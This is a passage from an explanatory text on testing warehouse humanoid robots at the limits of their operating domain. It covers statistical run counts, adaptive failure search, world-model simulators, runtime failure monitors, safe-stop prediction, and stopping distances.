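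Each value outside the domain needs two sets of runs, one with the runtime monitor on and one with it off. The monitor is the software that checks during operation whether the robot is still inside its domain. Testers switch it off to find out what happens if it fails to detect that the robot has left.

### Choosing simulation or hardware

Felske and colleagues describe PEGASUS, a German method for assessing automated driving. Developers run their scenarios in simulation, then on a proving ground, and finally in real traffic. For the humanoid, this would mean a simulator, a test hall and then a real warehouse. Each stage should remove the most dangerous failures before the next one, but the maker still has to decide which results to trust from each stage.

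Payload is easy to test on hardware, because weights cost almost nothing. Friction should also be tested on hardware, since simulators are weakest at modelling contact between surfaces. The maker can lay floor panels with different coatings, measure the friction of each against the robot's own sole material, and attach the robot to an overhead harness that catches it when it falls. Light is better tested in simulation, at least at first, because software can change the brightness of thousands of images in minutes. To test the 2-metre limit, the maker can pull a dummy along a rail towards the robot, so that a late stop injures nobody.

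### The 2026 test methods for legged robots

Makers can take some hardware tests from existing standards. ISO (2026) approved ISO 18646-5, a standard for legged service robots, on 24 July 2026. It describes how to specify and evaluate the way a complete robot moves. The scope of the final draft includes robots with two, four or more legs.

The standard's tests include stairs, slopes and obstacles. Li (2026) reports in *中国牵头制定！全球首个腿式机器人国际标准发布*, for the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, that a robot that walks well on flat ground may not do as well on these. Qiao Bo, who convenes ISO's study group on legged robots, says in *Economic Daily*'s *为全球机器人产业贡献“中国方案”* (2026) that until now makers have tested in their own ways and their figures did not match. The World Humanoid Robot Games already use the standard's methods for scoring, and a Chinese certification scheme has adopted its test indicators.

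ISO states that the standard is not intended for verifying or validating safety requirements. The final draft also lets the user choose which kinds of performance to test. The humanoid's maker could therefore use the slope method at 2.5, 3, 3.5 and 5 degrees, but would have to add the two-sided pass criterion itself. The domain excludes stairs, so the robot should refuse to climb on the stair course.

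Safety tests are in a separate document, ISO (2020), *Robotics — Application of ISO 13482 — Part 1: Safety-related test methods*, which applies to personal care robots. ISO 18646-5 is for service robots, so neither document is written for industrial humanoids, although the physical tests should transfer to them.

China has gone further and set figures. Six national standards for humanoids take effect on 1 April 2027, as *Beijing Daily*'s *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026) reports. They set a minimum walking speed of 1 m/s without a load on a flat floor, and a minimum success rate of 90 per cent for one arm grasping rigid objects. E Lei, head of standards at the Beijing humanoid robot centre that led the drafting of the part on movement, describes the figures as minimum requirements. A 90 per cent success rate would be far too low as a safety criterion, since a robot that only just met it would miss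 about one grasp in ten.

### Why 59 runs

The number 59 is a common choice for tests in which no failure is acceptable. If the robot fails 5 per cent of the time at some setting, its chance of completing n independent runs without a failure is 0.95ⁿ. That is 5.1 per cent for 58 runs and 4.8 per cent for 59, so after 59 clean runs the maker can state with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate at that setting is below 5 per cent. (The rule of three gives 60, because it is an approximation.)

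The same sum gives the number of clean runs for other failure rates:

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Whether 5 per cent is good enough depends on how often the robot works at the limit. If it crosses a floor at the friction limit five times a day, a 5 per cent fall rate means a fall every four days. Most warehouses would find that unacceptable, so the maker should treat 59 runs as a first screen and do 299 for any test where failure means a fall.

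A good robot can also fail the test. One that falls 1 time in 100 has only a 55 per cent chance of completing 59 runs without a fall. A maker that wants to allow for one fall needs 93 runs to support the same claim, and it has to choose that plan before testing starts. A team that extends the test to 93 runs only after seeing a fall in the first 59 gives a bad robot a second chance to pass. Under that policy, a robot with a 5 per cent failure rate would pass about 7.5 per cent of the time.

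For friction and payload, the maker might hold one attribute at its limit while varying the other, which gives three settings inside the domain and four outside. Each outside setting needs two sets of runs, so there are 11 sets of 59 runs. At three minutes each, the 649 runs take about 32 hours. The testers should vary the starting position, the tote and the panel's location between runs, because nearly identical crossings are not independent.

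### Gradual decline and sudden collapse

Imagine that the maker tests two policies on the same robot, with the runtime monitor off for the settings outside the domain. The following results are invented:

| Friction | Payload | Policy A: falls in 59 runs | Policy B: falls in 59 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 12 kg | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 12 kg | 1 | 0 |
| 0.45 | 12 kg | 5 | 54 |
| 0.35 | 12 kg | 22 | 59 |
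| 0.5 | 11.5 kg | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 12.5 kg | 2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 14 kg | 8 | 2 |

Policy B never fell at the settings inside the domain, so it is the better policy on those results alone. But its performance drops sharply between friction values of 0.5 and 0.45, and at 0.45 it fell in 54 of 59 runs. The friction instrument can be off by 0.05, so a floor measured at 0.5 may really be 0.45.

Policy A gets worse gradually. It fell once at the limit, so it did not pass there, and its true fall rate at that setting could be as high as 8 per cent. The maker can raise the friction limit to 0.55, where the policy did not fall, and test again just inside the new limit. A small error in measuring the floor would then add a few falls per hundred crossings rather than cause a fall on nearly every crossing. The robot also stumbles more often as the floor gets more slippery, so staff would have some warning.

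For a policy that collapses suddenly, the safety margin is the distance from the collapse point. It has to cover instrument error, wear on the soles between inspections, and any shift in the collapse point, which retraining or a heavier tote could cause. The maker should first locate the collapse point more precisely by testing on panels at about 0.475, measured many times to average out the error. It could then raise the written limit to 0.55 and have the site accept only readings of 0.6 or more.

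The payload rows show that one policy can have different margins at different limits. Policy B has almost no margin on friction but a comfortable one on weight, so a single statement about "the robot's safety margin" would be misleading.

Kim (2026), in *ROBOGATE*, measured a very gradual decline with a simulated two-fingered arm that picked up and placed objects. The arm followed a programmed routine, not a learned policy. Kim fitted a curve to 20,000 runs, in which μ is friction, m is the object's mass in kilograms and P is the chance of success:

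ln(P / (1 − P)) = −1.469 + 3.691μ − 0.419m − 1.400μm

The last term means that low friction and a heavy object together are worse than their separate effects would suggest. Setting P to one half gives the friction at which the arm succeeds half the time:

μ = (1.469 + 0.419m) / (3.691 − 1.400m)

The equation gives a friction value of 0.43 for a 0.1 kg object and 0.82 for a 1 kg object, although Kim's text gives 0.62 for the 1 kg object, which does not match the equation. Success then rises slowly with friction, and with the 0.1 kg object the arm needs friction of about 1.04 to succeed 90 per cent of the time.

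The 50 per cent line helps testers find where performance changes, but it is a poor safety limit. Kim suggests restricting this arm to friction above 0.49, which is roughly where it succeeded in half of all runs. A warehouse that applied the same rule to its humanoid would accept a floor on which the robot failed on about half its trips.

Averaging may also have smoothed the curve. Kim varied size, position and several other attributes at once. If an arm failed abruptly at 0.3 with light objects and at 0.7 with heavy ones, the average over both would look like a gentle slope. To find out whether failure is sudden, testers have to hold the other attributes constant.

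### Searching for failures

Limit-value tests find problems near the written limits, but a learned policy can also fail in the middle of its domain. For example, the humanoid might walk into a grey tote on a grey floor at 600 lux, with perfect friction and nothing in its hands. An adaptive search looks for such failures by using earlier results to choose each new test.

The search needs a score that shows how close each run came to failure. For the humanoid, this could be its largest tilt. Suppose it can recover from a tilt of up to 15 degrees, and three runs reach 4, 5 and 11 degrees. All three runs pass, but the search tries more settings like those of the third. If one of them gives 13 degrees, the search continues from there until the robot falls or the score stops getting worse. It can also restart from different settings, so that it doesn't use all its runs in one bad region.

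Kim used a simpler version with two stages. The first spread 20,000 simulated runs evenly over the possible conditions, half on the two-fingered arm and half on an arm with a suction gripper. The second added 10,000 runs of the two-fingered arm in conditions where it had succeeded between 30 and 70 per cent of the time, because conditions where it nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails reveal little about the boundary. All 30,000 runs took less than 14 hours on one workstation.

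Kim measured how often the resulting risk model ranked a failed run as riskier than a successful one, and the extra runs raised that figure modestly, from 75.4 to 78.0 per cent. This is weak evidence about learned policies because the result comes from a programmed arm and Kim works for the company behind the tool.

Any search method is designed to find bad conditions, so 200 falls in 1,000 searched runs do not mean that the robot falls on a fifth of its trips. To estimate the failure rate in use, the maker has to weight each result by how often its conditions occur there, a technique called importance sampling.

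The best evidence from learned robots on real hardware comes from *Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025), which tried to predict failures without running the robot in the difficult conditions. An image-editing model changes one thing in each of a set of ordinary camera images, such as the lighting or the colour of the table, and a second model discards unconvincing edits. The method then compares the policy's internal representation of each edited image with those of ordinary training images, and flags the edited image as an anomaly if the distance is too large. The predicted success rate is the share of edited images that are not flagged. The distance threshold is set so that this prediction is right in ordinary conditions.

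The group checked the predictions in more than 500 real trials, with two policies for grasping objects and twelve changed conditions. Both policies succeeded about 65 per cent of the time in ordinary conditions. For one of them, changing the height of the table by a few centimetres reduced success to about 10 per cent, while a person standing close to the table made little difference. The method correctly predicted that the table would matter far more. Its predictions were wrong by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. Part of that error is measurement noise, because each condition had only about 20 real trials.

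The group also used the predictions to improve the robot, recording about an hour of extra training data in each of the three conditions where it was predicted to do worst. After retraining, one policy did two to seven times better in those conditions, and two to five times better with lighting and background colours that the new data did not include.

For the humanoid, this method would work for light, glare and clutter, but not for payload, because a 14 kg tote can look exactly like a 12 kg one. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that it misses any change the cameras cannot see. It also uses only the first image of each run. They chose all twelve conditions in advance, so the method ranks conditions already suspected of causing problems and does not yet search adaptively for others. To extend it, they suggest starting with a few conditions and adding ones similar to those that look worst.

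### Testing in a learned world model

A world model is a neural network that predicts what the robot's cameras will show after each action. The policy chooses each action from the predicted images and the model predicts the next ones, so a whole run needs no robot or hand-built simulator.

Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, built a simulator from a video generator and compared its predictions with more than 1,600 real trials. It accurately ranked eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot. For the best version, it also predicted which changes would reduce performance most. Extra objects on the table had little effect, a new background had more, and an unfamiliar object to pick up had the most. The predicted success rates were consistently lower than the real ones, so the simulator was better for comparing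 conditions than for estimating how often the robot would fail in each.

The team then used it to look for unsafe behaviour by generating scenes in which the hazard is clear only from the image and the instruction together. When told "Quick, grab the red block!", the simulated robot touched a person's hand on the way to the block. When told to close a laptop, it closed the lid on a pair of scissors. The team set up both scenes with real props, and the robot behaved the same way.

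Each predicted run lasted only 8 seconds, in which the humanoid could walk 8 metres at most. The model was weak at simulating contact, especially with small objects, and sometimes made an object appear from nowhere. A model with these faults could help test how the humanoid reacts to strange totes or crowded aisles, but not whether its foot slips.

Jeon and Ye (2026) later reported even closer agreement with reality in *RoboWorld*, with a correlation of 0.989 between scores in their world model and scores on real robots, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relation. But *WorldFailBench* (2026) tested seven world models and found that agreement on success rates did not ensure that a model reproduced how a policy fails, or the conditions in which it goes from success to failure, which limit-value tests are meant to find.

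Many world models predict success too often. *MiraBench* (2026), which draws on human judgements of 906 generated videos, describes models that suppress failures and show the task going well. *DreamTrue* (2026) also found that predicted videos showed the job done when the robot had missed its grasp. A line through its baseline results has the equation y = 0.919x + 0.087, where x is the success rate in the reference test and y is the predicted rate. On this line, a policy that succeeds 90 per cent of the time has a predicted success rate of 91 per cent, while one that succeeds 10 per cent of the time has a predicted rate of 18 per cent. The error is therefore largest where the robot fails most, as it may just outside its domain. *DreamTrue*'s own model reduced the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, though the reference was another simulator and not a real robot.

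### Finding the simulator's faults instead of the robot's

An adaptive search looks for the worst result, which may come from a fault in the simulator rather than a weakness in the robot. For example, if a programming error creates a seam in the simulated floor where friction drops to zero, the search will soon send the humanoid there repeatedly. The maker could then spend weeks retraining the policy to handle a seam that exists only in the simulator.

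The more dangerous error is for a simulator to show success where the real robot would fail. The survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) points out that a policy trained or searched inside a world model is optimised against the model's own predictions, and recommends checking whether the policy can exploit false contacts or loopholes in the scoring. *WorldSimProbe* (2026) proposes a standard stricter than visual realism, in which the simulated robot must make the movement the policy commanded, and objects must change only as a result of that movement and its contacts. A tote that rises before the hands touch it would fail this check, however realistic the video looks.

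Kim's tests of learned models show how hard it can be to tell whether a failure comes from the model or the test set-up. The model GR00T N1.6 succeeded in 97.65 per cent of runs in one simulator and in none of 68 scenarios in another. Kim attributes this to the change of simulator, but the objects, scenes and cameras also differed. All seven learned models in the comparison scored zero, even in the ordinary scenarios. A programmed controller passed all 68, so the tasks were possible. The zeros may reflect a mismatch between the models and the test set-up as much as any weakness that would matter in a factory.

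The maker can tell the two kinds of error apart only by testing on the real robot. It should repeat the failures that the simulator predicts, starting with the most harmful, and drop those that the real robot doesn't reproduce. It should also repeat some of the passes, which teams are more likely to skip. Suppose the simulator passes the humanoid at 60 settings near its limits, and the maker picks 20 of these at random and tries them on the real robot. If the robot fails at 3, the best estimate is that about 9 of the 60 passes are wrong. Because the sample is so small, the true number could be anywhere from 3 to more than 20, so the maker should not rely on the other 40 until it has tested them too.

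## Detecting that the limits have been crossed and stopping safely

When a packer gives the warehouse humanoid a 14 kg tote, the robot should refuse it. To do so, it needs a runtime monitor that detects the excess weight and a way to stop without causing an accident.

Makers can choose from several kinds of monitor, which make different mistakes:

| Monitor | What it compares | An exit or failure it could miss | A needless stop it could cause |
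|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute monitor | Sensor readings with the written limits | A slippery floor, if no sensor measures friction | Light that hovers around 200 lux |
| Novelty monitor | Current inputs with the training data | A 14 kg tote that looks like a 12 kg one | A new poster on the wall |
| Failure predictor | The current run with earlier runs | A slip that takes a fraction of a second | A pause from which the robot would have recovered |

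### Measuring the attributes directly

An attribute monitor puts the current readings into the ODD formula, as the taxi's software did with rainfall. This works well for light, slope and payload, because sensors for them are cheap and staff can check the readings with their own instruments. It also makes stops easy to explain, because the log contains the reading that caused the stop, such as a light level of 190 lux.

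Sensor noise forces a choice between needless stops and late ones. Suppose the humanoid is in an aisle at 210 lux, and its light readings vary with a standard deviation of 10 lux. About one reading in six will be below the 200 lux limit. If the robot takes ten readings a second and stops at the first low one, it has an 82 per cent chance of stopping within a second, even though the aisle is bright enough. Averaging ten readings cuts the chance of a low result to less than 1 in 1,000. But the average may take up to a second to register a slight drop in light, and the robot can walk another metre in that time.

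A vehicle can also switch rapidly in and out of its domain when conditions hover around a fixed limit, such as 90 per cent humidity (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, 2026). A common remedy is to set separate thresholds for stopping and restarting. For example, the humanoid could stop below 200 lux and restart only above 230 lux.

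An attribute monitor cannot detect that the robot has crossed a limit if it doesn't measure that attribute. For the humanoid, the obvious gap is floor friction, which the site has to manage with drag tests and rules about spills.

### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

A novelty monitor needs no list of attributes. Like predictive red teaming, it measures how far the network's internal representation of the current images is from those of the training data, but it does so while the robot works. Each representation is a long list of numbers, called features. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, use a standard measure called the Mahalanobis distance:

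d² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

f is the current list of features, μ is its average over the training data, and Σ describes how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. A deviation increases d more in directions where the training data vary little. With one feature, d is the number of standard deviations from the average.

The maker then needs a threshold for d, and usually sets it by conformal prediction. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) gives an example with 19 successful runs per task, where the threshold is the highest score in any of them. If a twentieth successful run is like the others, each of the 20 is equally likely to have the highest score, so the chance of a false alarm is 1 in 20, or 5 per cent. To promise a 1 per cent chance, the maker would need 99 successful runs.

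This promise limits only false alarms, so the monitor could still miss most failures. It also holds only while conditions resemble those of the calibration runs. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* on a real two-armed robot that folds towels and cleans up spills. Their monitor, FAIL-Detect, learns from successful runs alone. They changed the conditions by starting with the towel crumpled next to an unfamiliar spatula, or by using a green towel when the training data had only white and grey ones. Most scoring methods then did worse with their original thresholds, and some marked nearly every run as a failure, including the successful ones. Recalibrating in the new conditions helped, but a maker cannot do that for conditions it hasn't foreseen.

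Agia found the same problem with simulated robots closing a box. When the boxes had unfamiliar sizes, the policy still succeeded 41 per cent of the time, but monitors that compared the scene with earlier successful runs flagged every one of those successes.

For a machine with a restrictive domain, some of these alarms would be correct. The humanoid should stop for an unlisted tote but not for a new poster, which no row of its table excludes. A novelty monitor may rate both as equally unfamiliar. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) handles cases like the poster by adding a vision-language model, which discards anomalies that don't threaten the task. That filter might also discard the unlisted tote, so the maker would have to give it the domain's limits as well as the task.

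### Predicting that the task will fail

A failure predictor looks for signs that a run is going wrong, whether or not the situation is new. *SAFE* (2025) trains a small network on the internal features of robot models during successful and failed runs. In one of these models, the features of failing runs moved into the same region even when the tasks differed. In simulation, the best versions of the detector gave a failed run a higher failure score than a successful one about 82 per cent of the time on familiar tasks and 78 per cent on new ones, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A simpler method based on distances between features reached 81 and 74 per cent, so the network's advantage was mostly on new tasks.

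Other methods check whether the robot keeps changing its plan. Many learned policies plan a short sequence of movements, carry out the first part and then plan again. If the new plan differs from the unused part of the old one, the policy may be switching between two ways round an obstacle. Agia's method samples many plans at each step and measures how much they change from one step to the next. On a real robot that pushed a chair under a table, it detected 8 of 10 failures. But it can miss a robot that steadily carries out the wrong plan, because the robot's plans stay consistent. In simulated tests where most failures were of this kind, the method detected only 44 per cent of failures.

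Agia therefore added a vision-language model that checks from video whether the task is progressing. The combined system caught 93 per cent of the simulated failures, but the false-alarm rate rose by 7 percentage points. On the real robot, it caught all 10 failures and wrongly flagged 1 of 10 successes. With so few runs, the true detection rate could be as low as 74 per cent. The alarms came 9.6 seconds into the run on average, and the cloud-hosted vision-language model took about 14 seconds to respond. That delay would be short enough for noticing that the humanoid was stuck in front of a rack, but far too long for preventing a collision.

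Checking many plans also takes time. When Xu and colleagues ran Agia's consistency check with 256 plans per step, each step took 1.45 seconds, compared with about 0.04 seconds for their own score. Seligmann and colleagues avoid the delay by comparing only the plans the robot has already made. They divide the disagreement between plans by the robot's speed, because a centimetre matters more in a slow, precise movement. They also average it over time, because an occasional change of plan is normal. Their monitor raises an alarm if either this score or the Mahalanobis distance is too high.

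They tested the combination with two robot models on six real tasks. The measure they used reaches 1 when a detector catches every failure without a false alarm:

| Task and model | Plan consistency | Mahalanobis distance | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks, π0.5 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Drawer, X-VLA | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Cups, π0.5 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

Combining the signals is sensible if the maker doesn't know how its robot will fail. Otherwise, one signal may work better, as in the blocks task. All of the signals can be weak, as in the cups task.

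### The price of needless stops

Every monitor has a threshold, and making it more sensitive catches more failures but also causes more needless stops. Xu and colleagues averaged the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged. Even when they chose the best scoring method for each case, this average was about 76 per cent in simulation and 74 per cent on real robots.

Suppose the humanoid's monitor is much better than that, catching 90 per cent of failing runs and wrongly flagging 5 per cent of good ones. If 1 run in 100 would fail, a day of 500 runs has 5 failing runs and 495 good ones. The monitor flags about 4.5 of the failing runs and 25 of the good ones, so about 85 per cent of its stops are needless. Staff who see this every day will start to ignore the alarms or ask for a looser threshold.

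A needless stop can also be dangerous. If the humanoid falls in 1 of every 1,000 stops, 25 needless stops a day would cause a fall about every 40 days. The maker can reduce this risk by matching the response to the alarm. The robot should refuse an overweight tote, but when it sees an unfamiliar image, it might only need to walk more slowly and message a supervisor.

### Why a humanoid cannot simply cut power

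On an industrial robot fixed in place, the red emergency button cuts the power and stops all movement. A humanoid's feet can push against the floor but not hold on to it, and the CMU Robotics Institute's *Knowing Their Limits* explains that the robot needs power to balance and control its joints. If the power is cut, it collapses, perhaps onto someone.

Digit is a humanoid robot made by Agility Robotics. The emergency stop on an earlier version keeps the motors powered until the robot can stop without falling, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. This is a Category 1 stop, in which the machine slows down under power and only then switches off. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that Digit has a safety controller whose functions meet performance level d, the second highest of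 five grades for the reliability of safety controls.

Even with a reliable button and controller, a safe stop depends on where the robot is and what it is doing when the stop begins. The fallback has to move the whole body into a stable pose, perhaps from the middle of a step or with both arms inside a rack.

### PRISM: predicting whether a stop will succeed

Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, built a monitor that predicts this. The group is from Carnegie Mellon University and Siemens, and it calls the method PRISM. The quantity it estimates is the chance that a stop will work if it begins now:

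V(x) = P(the robot reaches the safe pose in time, without a fall, forbidden collision or joint-limit violation, given that the stop begins in state x)

The state x includes the positions and movements of the robot's body. The safe-stoppable envelope is the set of states in which this chance is high enough:

Envelope = {x : V(x) ≥ α}

If the maker sets α at 0.99, for example, the envelope contains only states from which at least 99 per cent of stops would succeed. The envelope depends on the fallback, so a better fallback would enlarge it without any change to the hardware.

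Nobody can calculate V exactly for a machine with this many joints, and measuring it on hardware would mean many falls. The group therefore records states while the robot works, recreates each one in a simulator and starts the fallback from there. They label the state 1 if the simulated robot reaches the safe pose without an accident, and 0 if it doesn't. They then train a neural network on many such labels to estimate the probability that the fallback will succeed from a given state.

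A robot walking steadily in open space can nearly always stop, so PRISM, like Kim's two-stage search, concentrates on the states that are hard to classify:

1. Record three runs of the task, simulate stops from evenly spaced moments and train a first monitor.
2. Compare its predictions with known results on a separate set of states, and identify where its errors are largest.
3. Record three more runs, simulate many stops in those difficult parts and only a few elsewhere.
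4. Retrain the monitor on all the data and repeat from step 2.

The group tested PRISM on a Unitree G1, a small commercial humanoid with 29 joints. The robot picked up an object from a conveyor cart, walked to another area and put it down. Its safe pose was standing upright with its arms at its sides. For some of the recording, an augmented-reality headset showed virtual surroundings around the real robot, so that the robot could collide with a virtual cart instead of a real one.

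In the results below, the simulated stops are the training data, and the last two columns give the share of states that each monitor classified correctly:

| Test and sampling method | Runs | Simulated stops | Safe states | Unsafe states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, PRISM | 54 | 7,339 | 94.3% | 87.9% |
| Simulation, even sampling | 30 | 7,212 | 96.4% | 78.3% |
| Simulation, even sampling | 54 | 12,564 | 94.8% | 89.2% |
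| Real robot, PRISM | 33 | 4,099 | 70.0% | 94.1% |
| Real robot, even sampling | 20 | 4,169 | 82.2% | 88.7% |
| Real robot, even sampling | 33 | 6,820 | 77.3% | 93.3% |

In simulation, PRISM nearly matched even sampling over the same 54 runs with about 40 per cent fewer simulated stops. However, its accuracy on unsafe states improved unevenly, reaching 77.2 per cent after 42 runs and then rising by more than ten points over the last 12, so the final result may partly reflect luck.

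In five new runs on a real robot, PRISM recognised 94.1 per cent of the unsafe states but wrongly flagged 30 per cent of the safe ones. Sun and colleagues welcome this caution because a missed danger is worse than a false alarm. The labels for these states appear to come from simulated stops, so the test shows that PRISM can predict the simulator's results from real movements, but not that real stops would end the same way.

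In simulation, stopping was unsafe from about 28 per cent of the evenly sampled states, mostly while the robot was picking up or putting down the object. The legs were usually still, and the robot hit something as its upper body returned to the safe pose, because the fallback did not account for the robot's surroundings. The experiment is therefore better evidence about collisions with nearby equipment than about falls. The warehouse humanoid would have the same weakness whenever it reached into a rack.

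Changing the threshold shows how sharply caution and usefulness conflict. At a setting of 0.53, the monitor recognised about 94 per cent of both safe and unsafe states. At 0.47, it recognised 99.4 per cent of the unsafe states but only 62 per cent of the safe ones. (By the definition of the envelope, a lower threshold should be less cautious, so these settings probably apply to the predicted risk.)

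The monitor was also weaker on floors with more grip than usual, where it recognised 74.7 per cent of unsafe states instead of 88.8. Sun and colleagues explain that feet normally slip a little during a hard stop, and that if they can't, the robot may tip over the edge of its foot. The warehouse humanoid's domain requires friction of at least 0.5 but sets no maximum, so a rubber mat would satisfy it. The maker should test stops on such surfaces and may need to add an upper limit.

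Sun and colleagues' evidence doesn't support their suggestion that a detection rate above 99 per cent satisfies Safety Integrity Level 2, an industrial grade for safety functions. The figure comes from simulation, at a setting that would stop the robot constantly, and the grade also depends on hardware faults and on how engineers developed the software.

PRISM covers one fallback, one known task and one known environment, and it uses three cameras to track the robot's position. It would need new data for a different rack or tote. It would also need new data if the walking policy were retrained, because the robot would pass through different states. For now, the monitor warns a human operator, but the researchers hope that robots will eventually use it themselves.

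A robot that did so would need more than a rule to stop whenever the prediction is bad. If its arms are inside a rack and the fallback would swing them into a shelf, stopping immediately would cause the accident. The robot should withdraw its arms before stopping. Sun and colleagues propose recovery policies of this kind as future work.

### Letting the fallback define the domain

A maker can set the limits of a machine's domain so that the machine can always stop safely within them. Brettin and colleagues propose this for vehicles that a person can drive or assist from a distance. In their example, an automated car reaches a construction site outside its ODD and calls a remote operator to guide it through. The connection then fails, so the operator can no longer control the car. Nobody knows whether the car can reach a minimal risk condition, because its automated system was never designed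 for construction sites.

Braking alone is not reliably safe. In earlier simulations of a remotely driven car that lost its connection on a city street, several members of the group judged straight-line braking unsafe because a following driver could hit the car from behind.

Their solution is to allow remote driving only in conditions where the vehicle can stop safely without the operator. Suppose the automated system can drive only in sunshine, and a separate stopping system works in sunshine and rain but not in snow. The operator can then take over when it rains, but not when it snows. An authority might permit the vehicle on a given road in summer but not in winter, when snow is likely.

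This rule makes remote driving less appealing, because an operator can no longer rescue the vehicle from every situation its software cannot handle. The group also admits that the stopping system would count as Level 4 automation, which is hard to build. The proposal is a concept with a worked example, and the group has not tested it on a vehicle.

The same rule would help with humanoids, which may also call a remote operator when they get stuck. In the notation used for the taxi, it adds one condition:

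ODD = {x ∈ OD : Spec(x) is true, and the fallback works in x}

A task belongs in the warehouse humanoid's domain only if the fallback works throughout the task. By that standard, the conveyor task in the PRISM experiment would be outside the domain, because the robot spent more than a quarter of its time in states from which it could not stop safely. The maker could drop the task, but it would be better to improve the fallback, for example by having the robot step back before it lowers its arms.

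### A humanoid that sits down

In September 2026 Agility introduced Digit 5, which changes its pose in response to people. Earlier models had to work behind barriers, but Digit 5 can work near people without barriers, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). It detects people with sensors, can stop or sit to avoid a collision, and gives visible and audible signals before it moves. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear When You Come Close* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees as a person comes round a corner. Agility's technology chief says the robot can also step aside or stand still, depending on what sort of human presence it detects.

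Sitting down is a sensible fallback for a two-legged robot, because a seated robot has a shorter distance to fall and a shorter reach. To judge the design, a buyer would need to know how far away the robot detects people, how long it takes to sit, and whether it can sit safely while carrying a load of up to 50 pounds (23 kg).

Agility's fleet had logged more than 65,000 hours by the launch. Those hours are weak evidence for this new use because the earlier models worked behind barriers. Claims Journal also notes that humanoids with legs are still less predictable near people than similar robots on wheels, and pose a bigger safety risk.

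Koetsier (2026) reports in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* that Agility is working with FORT Robotics on protection that doesn't depend on the robot's own sensors. It includes systems that monitor the wider workplace and a pendant that lets a manager stop a robot at once. Agility's Digit 5 is due to ship in 2027.

### Recalculating the safe distance

The warehouse humanoid's original 2-metre limit assumed that it could react in 0.2 seconds and stop in 0.5. Suppose the maker now finds that the robot often falls when it stops that quickly with a full tote. It adopts a gentler fallback that slows the robot evenly from 1 m/s to a standstill in 2 seconds, and the monitor's extra processing raises the delay to 0.3 seconds. A person is walking towards the robot at 1.6 m/s:

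- The person covers 1.6 × 2.3 = 3.68 m.
- The robot covers 1 × 0.3 = 0.30 m before it starts to slow down.
- The robot covers ½ × 1 × 2 = 1.00 m while slowing down.

The total is 4.98 m. With the old limit of 2 m, the robot and the person would collide about 0.8 seconds after the person crossed it, while the robot was still moving at about 0.75 m/s. The limit in the table therefore has to rise to at least 5 m. A 5 m limit leaves only 2 cm to spare, so the maker should add a margin for sensor error and measure from the front of the tote.

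The person's walking accounts for almost three-quarters of the distance, so the time the robot takes to stop matters more than how far it travels. Each extra 0.1 seconds of delay adds 26 cm. If the robot also needed another 2 seconds to sit down before the person reached it, it would have to detect the person about 8.2 m away.

A 5-metre circle covers more than six times the floor area of a 2-metre one, so the robot will stop much more often. Walking at 0.5 m/s, with the same delay and the same rate of slowing, would reduce the required distance to about 2.5 m. The robot could slow to half speed when someone comes within about 5.6 m and stop only if they come within 2.5 m. People working 3 or 4 metres away would then slow the robot but not stop it.

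These rules work only if the robot can see far enough. If a rack hides everything more than 2 m away, a person could step out inside the stopping distance, whatever limit the table contains. To stop in time there, the robot would have to walk at no more than about 0.39 m/s. The maker can add that speed limit for blind corners or require the site to install sensors that detect people before the robot can.

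## Documenting what lies outside the domain

Suppose a warehouse manager wants to send the humanoid across a steel grating. The domain's table is restrictive and has no row for gratings, so they are outside the domain, but the manager cannot tell why. The robot may have fallen on every grating the maker tried, or the maker may never have tried one, or may never have thought of gratings at all. A manager who suspects an oversight will be tempted to send the robot across anyway.

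Published limits can leave the same doubt. Emesent's *Limitations & Safety* is a mapping company's guide for operators of Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics. It lists grass as an environment to avoid, but also as an acceptable surface, and warns only against wet grass. It also advises against working above 35 °C, although Boston Dynamics' *Spot Arm Safety and Operations Manual* (2025) gives the arm an upper limit of 45 °C. The lower figure might reflect extra caution, different equipment or a failure in the heat, and an operator working at 40 °C would want to know which.

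### A register of exclusions

The maker can answer such questions in a second document, a register of the conditions it has considered and left out. Each entry needs one of these reasons:

- **Known to be unsafe:** the robot failed in tests, or a calculation shows that it would.
- **Not tested:** the maker has too little evidence to say.
- **Legal or commercial:** the robot may cope, but a rule stands in the way or the maker doesn't want to support the use. It might have no engineers on call at night, for example.

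The manager's next step depends on why a condition is excluded. Nobody should experiment with a condition known to be unsafe. If the maker hasn't tested a condition, the manager can ask for a test. A commercial limit may be negotiable. If gratings appear in neither document, the maker has probably not considered them, and the manager should ask before trying one.

An exclusion can have more than one reason, and a maker might prefer to record the more flattering one. For example, if the robot kept falling in a cold store, the maker might enter "no customer demand" instead. The register should therefore state the evidence for every exclusion, including commercial ones, and a failed test should take precedence over any other reason.

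Here are five invented entries for the warehouse humanoid, assuming the maker chose the policy that got worse gradually in the limit tests.

| Excluded condition | Reason | Evidence | How often people bring it about |
|---|---|---|---|
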